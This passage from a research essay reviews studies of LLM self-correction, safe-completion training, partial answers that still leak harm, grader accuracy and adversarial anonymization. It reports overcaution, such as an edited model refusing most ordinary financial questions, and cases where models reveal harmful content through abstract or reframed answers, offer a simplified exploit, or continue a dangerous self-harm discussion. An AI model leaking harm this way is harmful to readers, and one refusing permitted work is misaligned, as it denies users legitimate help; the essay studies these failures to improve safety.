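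Refusal still can't help with the 20 disguised texts that passed after the first rewrite, because the critic never flagged them. To find these, a developer needs a held-out judge to examine a sample of approved answers. An automated judge needs careful testing first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories. For a critique loop, the test set should include rewrites that the critic has already passed, and people should check what a reader could still learn from them.

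## What changes inside a model that corrects itself

The evidence so far comes from the text a loop produces. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also test whether an instruction to correct an answer changes how the model represents harm or only the words it writes. Most of this research concerns toxic language and stereotypes, and it usually leaves out the critique. Instead, the model receives a general instruction, such as to avoid relying on stereotypes, and answers again. Researchers call this intrinsic moral self-correction.

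### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately, and researchers often treat them as where a model stores knowledge.

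People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "toxic" from a hidden state. A linear probe learns one weight for each number, and together the weights define a direction, w. The cosine measures how closely a new hidden state, h, points in that direction:

cos(h, w) = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

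A probe may pick up information that the model has but doesn't use. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) therefore uses the same direction in the model's hidden states for two tests. The first checks whether harmfulness can be read from that direction, and the second adds or removes the direction to see whether the model's refusals change.

### The superficial hypothesis

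Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* that self-correction is superficial because the instruction to self-correct helps a model find a shortcut to acceptable output without much reducing the immorality represented inside it. They tested a version of Mistral 7B without safety training on answering questions about social bias and continuing text without being toxic. Self-correction improved the output on every task.

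The change inside the model looked much smaller. The researchers trained a toxicity probe on a public collection of online comments and reported its readings on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is less toxic. Correction made no clear difference before the 23rd layer. From that layer on, the readings ranged from about 0.98 to about 1.03.

Liu and colleagues compared the model's hidden states on the bias questions with its hidden states for statements they had written to be biased. The attention heads became less biased with each round, but from the second round the feed-forward layers were more biased than with no correction. The researchers took this to mean that the instruction changes which tokens the model associates with each other, but not the immoral knowledge it retrieves.

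They also read the corrections of 300 randomly chosen prompts, and 87% followed a similar pattern in which the model tended to add harmless text and repeat the toxic phrase. One example is a news item about the goalkeeper Hope Solo's suspension for calling the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". The second version keeps the insult and adds that many people found the remark toxic and that Solo has apologised. The third also keeps the insult and adds a sentence about the effect on the team and the sport.

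This is the strongest part of the evidence on hazardous information, because adding text doesn't remove anything a reader could learn. The example is less clear-cut, because the insult is a quotation in a news report and deleting it would leave the suspension unexplained. The 87% figure also describes how the text developed over the rounds, not how many harmful statements survived.

The probe readings are harder to interpret. The 0-to-2 scale fits cosine distance, 1 − cos(h, w), where h is the hidden state and w points towards non-toxic text. If so, the cosine rose from −0.03 to 0.02. Even harmless text would not reach a reading of zero, because its hidden state also has to represent topic and grammar and so would not point exactly along w. Liu and colleagues stress that the reading stayed far from zero after correction, but a better comparison would be the reading for similar text that was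 never toxic.

Small differences in the bias readings can also matter. The same researchers used readings from 28 layers to predict, with 88% to 98% accuracy, whether one instruction would succeed where another had failed. When an instruction included the correct answer, the model's score rose to 100%, although its hidden states still showed some bias. So, at least on multiple-choice questions, unbiased answers don't guarantee that the hidden states are free of bias.

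### Convergence over ten rounds

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) followed the process for longer in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, running up to ten rounds. They found that performance improved and then settled. Toxicity settled after about six rounds on average. On social bias questions and jailbreak defense, the model did best after one round and then stayed at that level. The study is dated October 2025, but its main experiments had already appeared in 2024 in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, by Liu, Mao and colleagues.

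The explanation treats the model as if it had two "concepts" available, one moral and one immoral. For an input x and an answer y:

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) × p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) × p(immoral | x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes an acceptable answer 95% of the time under the moral concept and 40% of the time under the immoral one. If each concept is equally likely, 67.5% of answers are acceptable. An instruction that raises the moral concept's probability to 90% increases this to 89.5%. Answers under the immoral concept are still acceptable only 40% of the time, but the model relies on that concept less often.

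An instruction can also make answers less acceptable. In the example, lowering the moral concept's probability to 10% would reduce acceptable answers to 45.5%. Earlier corrections gave no lasting protection against this. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the probe reading immediately became much more toxic, even though every other instruction had been moral.

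That fits the superficial hypothesis, and the convergence study calls its results strong evidence for it. However, any model that follows instructions should represent a request for toxic text differently from a request for polite text. The reversal shows that the shift depends on the current instruction, but not that the corrected text still contained harm.

Models' answers show a similar weakness. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found that the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 became less fair on every task when told to be biased. It also found that self-correction worked in a 3.8-billion-parameter model with good safety training. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) had put the minimum size at 22 billion parameters.

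As in the earlier experiments, a stable score doesn't show that the harm is gone. In the convergence study, the model's uncertainty kept falling after its performance had levelled off, so a model may grow more confident in an answer without making it less harmful.

The convergence study used Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of Mistral 7B, so both sets of probe readings come from essentially one model.

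### Tests on more models

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the evidence to six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters, three of them from the Mistral family. To measure the shift that the correction produced, they averaged the hidden states over each answer and subtracted the average for the first answer from the average for its revision. They then compared this shift with the difference between the model's average hidden states for non-toxic and toxic text.

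The two pointed in similar directions. An instruction to make text more toxic moved the hidden states the opposite way, and an instruction to be more concise had a weaker effect. The researchers also added the average shift to the hidden states of models that had received no correction instruction. In all six models, this lowered toxicity more than the strongest written instruction did. They reported the best result from many settings, which favours the added shift, but the test still shows that the internal change can cause the change in output.

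Self-correction moves the hidden states in a direction that matters, so calling it "superficial" shouldn't imply that nothing relevant happens inside the model. But like any instruction in a prompt, it doesn't change the weights, so whatever harmful material the model learned in training is still there.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model had to continue a sentence in which the narrator violently attacks somebody. In its first continuation, the narrator kicks the victim's legs. In the revision, the victim kicks out in panic while trying to stay upright, and the toxicity score falls from 0.975 to 0.001. The model changed what happens in the story instead of adding a disclaimer, so the pattern in the Hope Solo example isn't universal.

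Most of the improvement again came early. The first of four rounds accounted for 83% to 94% of the total fall in toxicity, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the toxicity score fell from 0.57 to 0.19 after one round and to 0.15 after four.

### Correcting without recognising the problem

If a model corrected its answers by recognising what was wrong with them, it should be able to identify the problem when asked. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, using questions about gender, age and nationality. When a model had avoided a stereotype, it could correctly say whether a particular group was being stereotyped only 63% to 67% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, because the question was yes-or-no. Adding detailed explanations of the stereotype to the models' training data made their corrections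 worse in nearly every case.

*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap for toxicity. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were shown two of their own answers from different rounds and had to pick the less toxic one. Mistral 7B picked correctly less often than it had made its answers less toxic. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because two answers from late rounds may be almost identical.

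A model can follow a general instruction to make its response harmless without identifying which sentence caused the problem. This may help explain why inaccurate critiques in Constitutional AI could still lead to less harmful revisions.

When the same study gave Mistral 7B feedback from a stronger model, Mistral's average toxicity score fell to 0.022, compared with 0.043 with only a general instruction and 0.053 with no correction. Removing the feedback from the input didn't change the probe reading, which suggests that the reading is an incomplete guide to the output. The researchers concluded that the model was relying on superficial word associations, but it's also possible that the feedback changed something the probe didn't measure.

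### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

More recent research suggests that a single internal score for "immorality" is too simple. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Hidden states at the last token of the user's request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the full prompt, a few tokens later, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' presentation.

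A simple experiment further distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. The researchers asked a model whether a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction to its hidden states changed the answer to yes, but adding the refusal direction generally didn't. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Some successful attacks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

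These measurements describe the model while it reads the request. *HARC* (2026) also measured the answer's tokens, which are closer to what a critique loop judges. The two directions differed most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the general structure appeared in five model families.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied models with up to 32 billion parameters. They looked for weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These were at most about 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Even with the models' refusals bypassed, harmfulness scores fell by 82% to 95% in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, while scores on a trivia test fell by no more than five percentage points. The harmfulness scores reflected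 how specific and relevant the harmful information was, so a vague answer scored low.

The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though less well than before. Llama wrongly flagged 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%, and began refusing 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice. Further training restored much of the harmful ability, which suggests that most of the underlying knowledge had survived.

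The separation was clearer in larger models and in those with more safety training. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same procedure with the same limit on lost accuracy reduced harmfulness by only 12%. The evidence for the superficial hypothesis therefore comes from a model family that seems unusual in this respect. Larger models with more safety training may behave differently when they correct themselves, but nobody appears to have repeated the original probe experiment on one of them.

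These results also suggest that a good reviser's hidden states need not be free of harmful ideas. A critic has to represent a harmful idea to recognise it, and in many loops the same model is both critic and reviser. Orgad and colleagues argue that an ideal safety system would understand harm without being able to produce it.

### What a probe reading means for a reader

Models with equally safe output can differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one of each pair of small Qwen models on 1,000 harmful examples, then gave both models the same safety training. Both refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then translated the hidden states behind the answers into words, took the 20 most likely words at each point, and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The models trained on harmful examples had slightly more of these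 words. The largest average difference, in the 4-billion-parameter models, was about 0.1 words out of 20.

Along with that small difference, the models with the harmful history became unsafe more quickly when the researchers trained both kinds on harmful examples again. Internal readings may therefore help developers predict how a model will behave after further training. But two identical refusals give a reader the same information, whatever the models' hidden states contain.

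When a reviser deletes a building's alarm code from a piece of advice, the code is still in its prompt and probably in its hidden states. A probe might find it there, but someone who reads only the rewritten advice would normally learn nothing about it. A correction that is superficial in Liu and colleagues' sense can therefore still produce a text without the harmful content. Conversely, dangerous instructions that are politely worded could get a good reading from a toxicity probe and still reveal all the harmful information.

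Probes could still be useful as critics. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness direction and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion. With Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. To check a rewrite with a probe, a developer could give the rewrite to a fresh copy of the model without the draft or the correction instruction, so that neither affected the probe's reading. The probe would need training on hazardous information instead of toxic comments, and it would still miss some kinds of harmful content. *Before the Last Token* (2026), which examines where one such safety probe fails, does not treat the directions it finds as universal features of harmfulness.

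## What remains when operational detail is taken out

One way to edit a harmful answer is to remove operational detail, such as quantities, settings and steps, and leave a general discussion. Suppose a critic asks for a less specific version of the answer that discloses a building's alarm code. An abstract rewrite might replace the digits with a statement that the code is the year the building opened, but anyone who looks up that year can still get in. A reframed rewrite, like the replacement described earlier, would instead explain how to choose a secure code.

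Most research on this difference tests models on single answers, not in critique loops. It is still relevant to loops because a reviser given a harmful draft has to make the same choice.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the more suspicious one.

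For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completion, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts a topic without banning it, the model gives high-level guidance without operational detail. If even that guidance would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

Training first shows the model examples of reasoning about the safety policy and answering accordingly. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to:

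reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A complete answer that seriously violates the policy might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score counts this kind of indirect help, so when the model can't do what the user asked, offering something safe and useful can get a higher reward than flatly refusing.

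The reward depends on the safety score, so if the scorer gives full marks to a general answer that still conveys the harmful idea, training will make such answers more common. OpenAI's policy also favours general answers. It bans answers that would materially lower the barrier to wrongdoing but allows broad overviews, such as one of common car theft methods.

### What safe completion improved

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests and about equally safe answers to other requests. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's for benign and dual-use requests. For malicious requests, they scored more than one point higher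 on a four-point helpfulness scale.

In the production comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe completion may not account for the whole improvement.

The researchers separately tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. In the controlled comparison, safe completion left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point. In the production comparison, an automated grader rated the severity of each unsafe answer based on how bad and how likely the potential harm was. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

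These percentages leave out the safe answers. The severe share could therefore fall if a model replaced some refusals with mildly unsafe answers, which would increase the total number of unsafe answers. That probably didn't happen here, because GPT-5 was also safer than o3 overall on these prompts.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

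| Comparison | Safe answers | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production: GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled comparison, safe completion also reduced by a third the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. These are good reasons to think partial answers can be both safer and more useful. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and they may not have recognised what a specialist could do with a vague answer.

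An outside test was less favourable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on self-harm, eating disorders and related topics. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 of 120 answers and GPT-4o in 52, according to Futurism. The 11-answer difference could partly be chance, and OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with a different older model. But CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* gives an example of how a partial answer can fail. GPT-5 promised to leave out methods of self-harm, then continued to discuss the dangerous question.

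### High-level answers can still be unsafe

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this kind of answer more systematically. They built 115 sets of prompts. Each set covers a single task and contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use request. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the final sets. The researchers tested 20 models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers.

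They sorted the answers to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave. The table shows averages across the models.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe within this kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer, reframed task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

The models almost never refused. High-level answers made up only about a fifth of the total, but multiplying each answer type's share by its unsafe rate suggests that they accounted for more than a third of the unsafe answers.

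Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without a procedure can still reveal how something works, where it is weak or what strategy to use. Their results support this. Models stayed safe across the benign, dual-use and malicious versions of a request most often when users wanted plans or procedures, and did worse when users wanted explanations or troubleshooting, where a description of why something fails may be the harmful part. A critic that checks only for step-by-step instructions would miss harmful content of this kind.

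Partial answers to risky requests are also common in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still give some help with dual-use requests about protein design. Counting refusals doesn't show how much help these answers give.

### Why both results can be right

The studies by Yuan and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues seem to disagree about high-level answers because they measure different things. OpenAI's severity figures describe how harmful the unsafe answers are, while the *OpenSafeIntent* figures describe how often each kind of answer is unsafe. Suppose two models each give 20 unsafe answers out of 100, of which nine are severe for the older model and three for the newer one. The severe share of unsafe answers falls from 45% to 15%, while the rate of unsafe answers stays at 20%.

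Removing detail may therefore make harmful answers less dangerous without making them safe. *OpenSafeIntent* doesn't report average severity for each kind of answer, so the unsafe high-level answers could be milder than the unsafe direct ones. The two studies' standards may also differ, so the same general answer could count as safe in one and unsafe in the other. OpenAI's policy explicitly permits some general information, while the *OpenSafeIntent* grader starts from a score for the severity of harm.

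The gap between high-level and reframed answers may also reflect differences in the requests. The models determined the form of each answer, and they may have given high-level answers mostly to the riskiest requests. Suppose that answers to risky requests are unsafe 70% of the time and answers to other requests 10% of the time, whatever form they take. If 80% of high-level answers but only 15% of reframed ones were to risky requests, then 58% of high-level answers and 19% of reframed answers would be unsafe. These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce the real results, even though reframing has no effect in the example.

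Such extreme sorting seems unlikely, so reframing probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The comparison between high-level and direct answers is even harder to interpret. A model presumably answers directly when a request appears low-risk, so the direct answers may have involved easier requests. For the same request, a high-level answer could well be safer than a direct one.

A reframed answer is defined as one that turns the request into a *safer* task, so whoever sorts the answers may be less likely to call an unsafe one reframed. Even so, almost one in five reframed answers was unsafe, so a critic shouldn't approve a rewrite just because it changes the task.

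### Small changes in wording

Each dual-use request had four paraphrases, to test whether the safety of the answers depended on wording. Of the sets made up of a request and its paraphrases, 53.24% received only safe answers, 21.39% only unsafe ones, and 25.37% a mixture.

Some of the mixed results may come from the models' settings rather than the paraphrases. Uppaal and colleagues ran most of the models at their defaults, which can produce different answers to an identical prompt. Either way, one safe answer gives a developer only weak evidence that the next will be safe.

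If every answer independently had a one-in-three chance of being unsafe, about 13% of the sets would be entirely safe and fewer than 1% would be entirely unsafe. Both actual figures are much higher, which suggests that some requests are consistently difficult for a given model. Rewording those requests is unlikely to make the answers safe.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that safe answers varied in usefulness. Within a set, the most and least useful safe answers differed by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviser may therefore produce a safe rewrite but still remove more useful content than necessary.

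### Failing to see a risk and failing to act on it

A model may give an unsafe answer because it doesn't recognise the risk, or because it recognises the risk but fails to limit its answer. To separate these cases, Uppaal and colleagues again showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely. The model didn't see its earlier answers and had to choose, for each request, between an unrestricted answer, a limited answer and a refusal.

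If the model chose an unrestricted answer, the researchers counted the original mistake as a detection failure. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted an execution failure, because the model had detected that something should be withheld. Both kinds were common, but the mix varied widely between models, sometimes even between those with similar rates of unsafe answers. GPT-5.4's mistakes were more often execution failures.

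When the same model acts as critic and reviser, the usefulness of a separate critique depends on the kind of failure. It could help with an execution failure, since the model can recognise the risk when it considers only the request. It would do little about a detection failure, because the critic would probably miss the same risk.

The test may overstate how well models recognise risk, because asking a model to choose the right response strategy suggests that the request could be dangerous. Some execution failures may also be failures of strategy. A model could plan a limited, high-level answer, write it as planned, and still reveal something harmful. Following the plan more carefully wouldn't help, because the plan was inadequate.

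### Whether graders can tell what is left

All these percentages depend on a grader's ability to judge partial answers, and *OpenSafeIntent* shows why that is difficult. Four computer science students scored 120 answers from 0 to 3 for severity of harm. The automated grader's scores averaged 0.71 points lower than the students' on dual-use requests, but only 0.08 points lower on both benign and malicious requests.

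The true unsafe rates may therefore be higher than reported. The students also disagreed with one another most on dual-use requests, and they rated answers from only one model. The check doesn't show whether the bias was the same for high-level and reframed answers. If the grader missed more harm in one kind, the true gap between their unsafe rates could be larger or smaller than it appears.

Adding a fixed correction to an automated judge's harm scores might not work. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, an automated judge and three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored the same 50 harmful responses. The judge's scores averaged 18.4 points higher than the specialists', but the gap was smaller for the most harmful content. Adding more judges may not help much either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*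 (2026) found that agreement between judges depended on both the criterion and the type of harm.

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested automated verifiers on a task closer to a critic's job, editing biology answers in controlled ways and checking whether the verifiers' scores changed in the right direction. When verifiers scored several criteria at once, they were right only 36.1% to 59.4% of the time, well below the study's 90% requirement. Mahato therefore drew no conclusions about whether safeguards had removed harmful content, since a label such as "redacted" doesn't show what information is left.

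In a follow-up experiment with 240 edits, scoring one criterion at a time raised the verifiers' accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and using a few ordered categories instead of a continuous score raised it by 10.8. Requiring verifiers to locate the relevant passage before classifying it lowered accuracy by 22.4 points, mainly because two of the three model families often failed to follow the format. The edits came from templates, and no biologist checked whether they changed how dangerous an answer was. Still, the results suggest that a critic should answer a narrow question about what remains instead of giving one overall safety score.

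### Reframing the request and the answer

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, built a method around reframing. It has three steps:

1. The model rewrites a sensitive request as a safer one, assuming that the user has a legitimate need.
2. The model revises its original answer, using the safer request as a guide.
3. The researchers train the model to give the revised answer when it receives the original request.

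The guidelines for rewriting requests draw on moral philosophy, including John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Before training, an automated judge discards revisions that aren't more helpful than the original answer.

The method made five of the seven models more helpful. Llama 3.1 8B improved most: the judge preferred the model's new answers in 89.7% of comparisons and its old ones in 9.1%. For the two Mistral models, which did not improve, the judge preferred the original answers in 54.3% and 60.8% of comparisons. The same judge had selected the training answers, which could have favoured the trained models, but two other judges largely agreed with it when the researchers rechecked four of the models.

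The safety results are less informative about removal. For the six models with published results, the judge rated the old and new answers as equally harmless at least 91% of the time. Many of the original answers were already refusals, and the revision prompt instructs the model to keep a refusal and add helpful content, or to return a draft unchanged if it is already helpful and complete. These instructions suit overcautious answers but could leave a harmful one intact. *SHARD* therefore shows that reframing can often make an answer more helpful without making it more harmful, but it does not show that reframing removes harm from a draft.

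The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model changed the most in harmlessness. The judge rated its new answers less harmful than the old ones in 9% of comparisons and more harmful in none. It was also one of the two models that became less helpful, so some of the content its answers lost may have been both useful and harmful.

Manoranjan and colleagues also checked the answers with Llama Guard 3, which rated 91.5% to 100% of them safe, depending on the model. That supports their conclusion, but the earlier research on paraphrases shows that guard models can miss politely worded harmful content. In a separate test of 400 harmful requests, the trained models complied with 0.25% to 38.8% of them, and the Mistral models complied most often.

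Most of the improvement came from revising the answer. In one test, the full method, which both rewrites the request to be safer and revises the answer, made Qwen3.5 9B's answers more helpful in 48.5% of comparisons and less helpful in 7.3%. Without rewriting the request, the results were nearly as good, at 49.7% and 11.9%. Without revising the answer, 21.3% were more helpful and 74.9% were less helpful. This is probably because an answer to the safer request alone can miss what the user wanted, so a reviser may need to see both versions of the request.

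### Telling a reviser to be more general

An instruction to "make this more general" specifies how the rewrite should look, but not what it should withhold. The reviser can comply by deleting every number and step while keeping the idea that made the answer dangerous. A critic looking for numbers and steps would then approve the laundered answer. Measured by leakage, the abstract version of the alarm answer could be as harmful as the original if the reader knows when the building opened.

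Clearer safety instructions may not solve the problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different instructions for handling the same requests. They measured how well the models' refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones with:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) shows how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones. H is the share of unsafe requests it refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a new instruction raises refusals of unsafe requests from 80% to 90%, but also raises refusals of safe ones from 5% to 11.5%. d′ is about 2.5 both before and after the change, so the model refuses more often but is no better at telling the requests apart.

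Gupta and Tanwisuth found something similar. More explicit instructions made models more willing to refuse but did not significantly change d′. Instructions to offer safe help raised the share of such answers from 2.77% to 6.75%. A low share was partly to be expected, because about three-quarters of the test items concerned conflicting instructions, where safe help was rarely the right response. The study tested only first answers, but a reviser told to be more cautious could likewise remove more content, both harmful and harmless, without getting better at telling them apart.

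A better instruction would specify what the reader must not be able to work out and which legitimate task the rewrite should help with. For the alarm answer, the instruction could be to help with maintenance without giving any clue to the code. The critic could then check separately whether the rewrite contains clues to the code in any form and whether its advice is useful.

The reviser also has to stay with the safer task. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which changes a model's internal states to encourage constructive alternatives, gives an example where a user asks for software that exploits a security flaw. When the researchers encouraged alternatives but not refusal, the model said it couldn't help, then offered a simplified version of the software. When they encouraged both, it refused and revealed nothing harmful. This is only one example, but it shows that an apparent alternative can bring back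 the original task on a smaller scale.

Some requests have no safer version that would meet the user's need. Manoranjan and colleagues found that when a request had no plausible legitimate purpose, their method produced another refusal. A legitimate user may also need the same fact that would help an attacker, and any wording that conveys it to the user would also convey it to the attacker.

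## Rewriting against a critic that tries to recover the secret

Private facts are easier to test than dangerous procedures, because each one has a right answer. If a writer is 25, researchers can show a reader the writer's comment before and after a rewrite and check whether the reader still guesses the age correctly. They have done this over several rounds of critique and rewriting, so these tests are the most direct evidence on whether information still leaks after repeated revision.

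### Guessing, editing and guessing again

Most of the critics described so far judge whether a text looks harmful. In adversarial anonymization, the method that Staab and colleagues introduced, the critic tries to recover the secret:

1. The critic reads the text, guesses facts about the writer from a fixed list, such as age or location, and explains each guess.
2. If it can't infer any of them, the loop stops.
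3. Otherwise, the reviser receives the text and the guesses, and removes or generalizes the clues behind them.
4. The new text goes back to the critic, unless the rounds have run out.

Both models see only the current text, so a deleted clue can't return from an old draft, and the critic can't base its guess on earlier versions. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex. The critic then relied on subtler uses of language, and after the second round it could no longer infer the writer's sex with any certainty.

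Masking one phrase isn't enough if another reveals the same fact. For example, a comment says "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" and then "Now I am 25". The usual measure would give a tool that hides only the second phrase a score of about 50%, because it found half of the sensitive text. But the first iPhone came out in 2007, so the writer was born around 1998, and anyone who can see the date of the comment can work out the age. Hiding only the first phrase leaves the age stated outright. Staab and colleagues therefore count a fact as protected only if a strong reader can no longer infer it.

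### What the rounds removed and what they left

The main test used comments from 426 Reddit users and covered eight kinds of personal fact: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 was the final reader.

| Text | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original comments | 86.7% |
| After masking by Microsoft's Azure tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of the loop | 45.3% |
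| After five rounds of the loop | 41.6% |

The loop clearly removed information. When a model only paraphrased the comments, the reader's accuracy changed little, so new wording alone can't explain the drop in accuracy under the loop.

The critique also helped protect the writers. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing any guesses, five rounds protected them less than two rounds of the full loop. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, leaving out the critique barely changed the results for large models. This is probably because a reviser can often recognise harmful advice without help but can easily overlook a clue like the left shark until somebody points out what it reveals.

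Much still remained after five rounds, though the 41.6% is hard to interpret. Some correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, after the loop had removed every mention of a writer's sex from a comment about lipstick, GPT-4 could still guess that the writer was a woman. GPT-4 also rated its own guesses as less certain after the loop. Without a control, such as guesses made from unrelated comments, we can't tell how many correct guesses came from clues in the text.

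The remaining facts were also less specific. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%. After Azure's masking, it could name the right city in 24.6%. A country narrows down the possible writers much less than a city does.

GPT-4 was both the critic and the final reader, which could make the loop look better than it was. Staab and colleagues checked this by using Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus as readers. Their results closely matched GPT-4's for four rounds, but after the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about 4%. Staab and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had focused too much on passages that fitted its own partly biased guesses. This looks like a small amount of laundering, since the last round protected against GPT-4 more than against other readers.

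The comments lost some of their meaning with each extra round. Fifty people rated a set of synthetic comments, and their average score for preserved meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Readability stayed at about 0.9, while Azure scored 0.38 because it replaces words with asterisks.

Weaker models missed more clues. Yi-34B, an open model, struggled to improve on two of the four kinds of fact that the researchers examined most closely. After one round, its rewrites scored higher on usefulness than GPT-4's, but only because it had detected fewer clues and so changed less. A good usefulness score can therefore indicate a poor critic. *Look Twice before You Leap* warns of a different failure, in which the text loses most of its usefulness when small local models run the loop.

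### Readers who already know something

The reader in these tests knew nothing about the writer in advance. Xin and colleagues tested an attacker who knew three facts from a person's record, worded differently from the original. A search tool found the sanitized record that best matched those facts. A language model then scored, claim by claim, how much of the original record the matched one still revealed.

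The researchers used patient profiles from medical exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. For synthetic rewriting, they trained a small model on the original records and had it write new ones. The table shows the share of information the attacker could still infer.

| Method | Patient profiles | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitization | 85% | 85% |
| Masking with Azure | 74% | 74% |
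| Rewriting and paraphrasing without guesses | 67% | 62% |
| Three rounds of adversarial anonymization | 47% | 54% |
| Synthetic rewriting | 48% | 17% |

The three known facts alone were enough to infer 20% of a patient profile and 35% of a conversation, so not everything in the table came from the sanitized text. These figures are also lower bounds, because a better attacker might recover more.

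Azure's result shows that a narrow check can overstate privacy. When the researchers used Azure to check its own masked patient profiles for remaining personal identifiers, the profiles scored 0.99 out of 1 for privacy. Azure had removed almost everything it could recognise, but the attacker could still infer most of the information.

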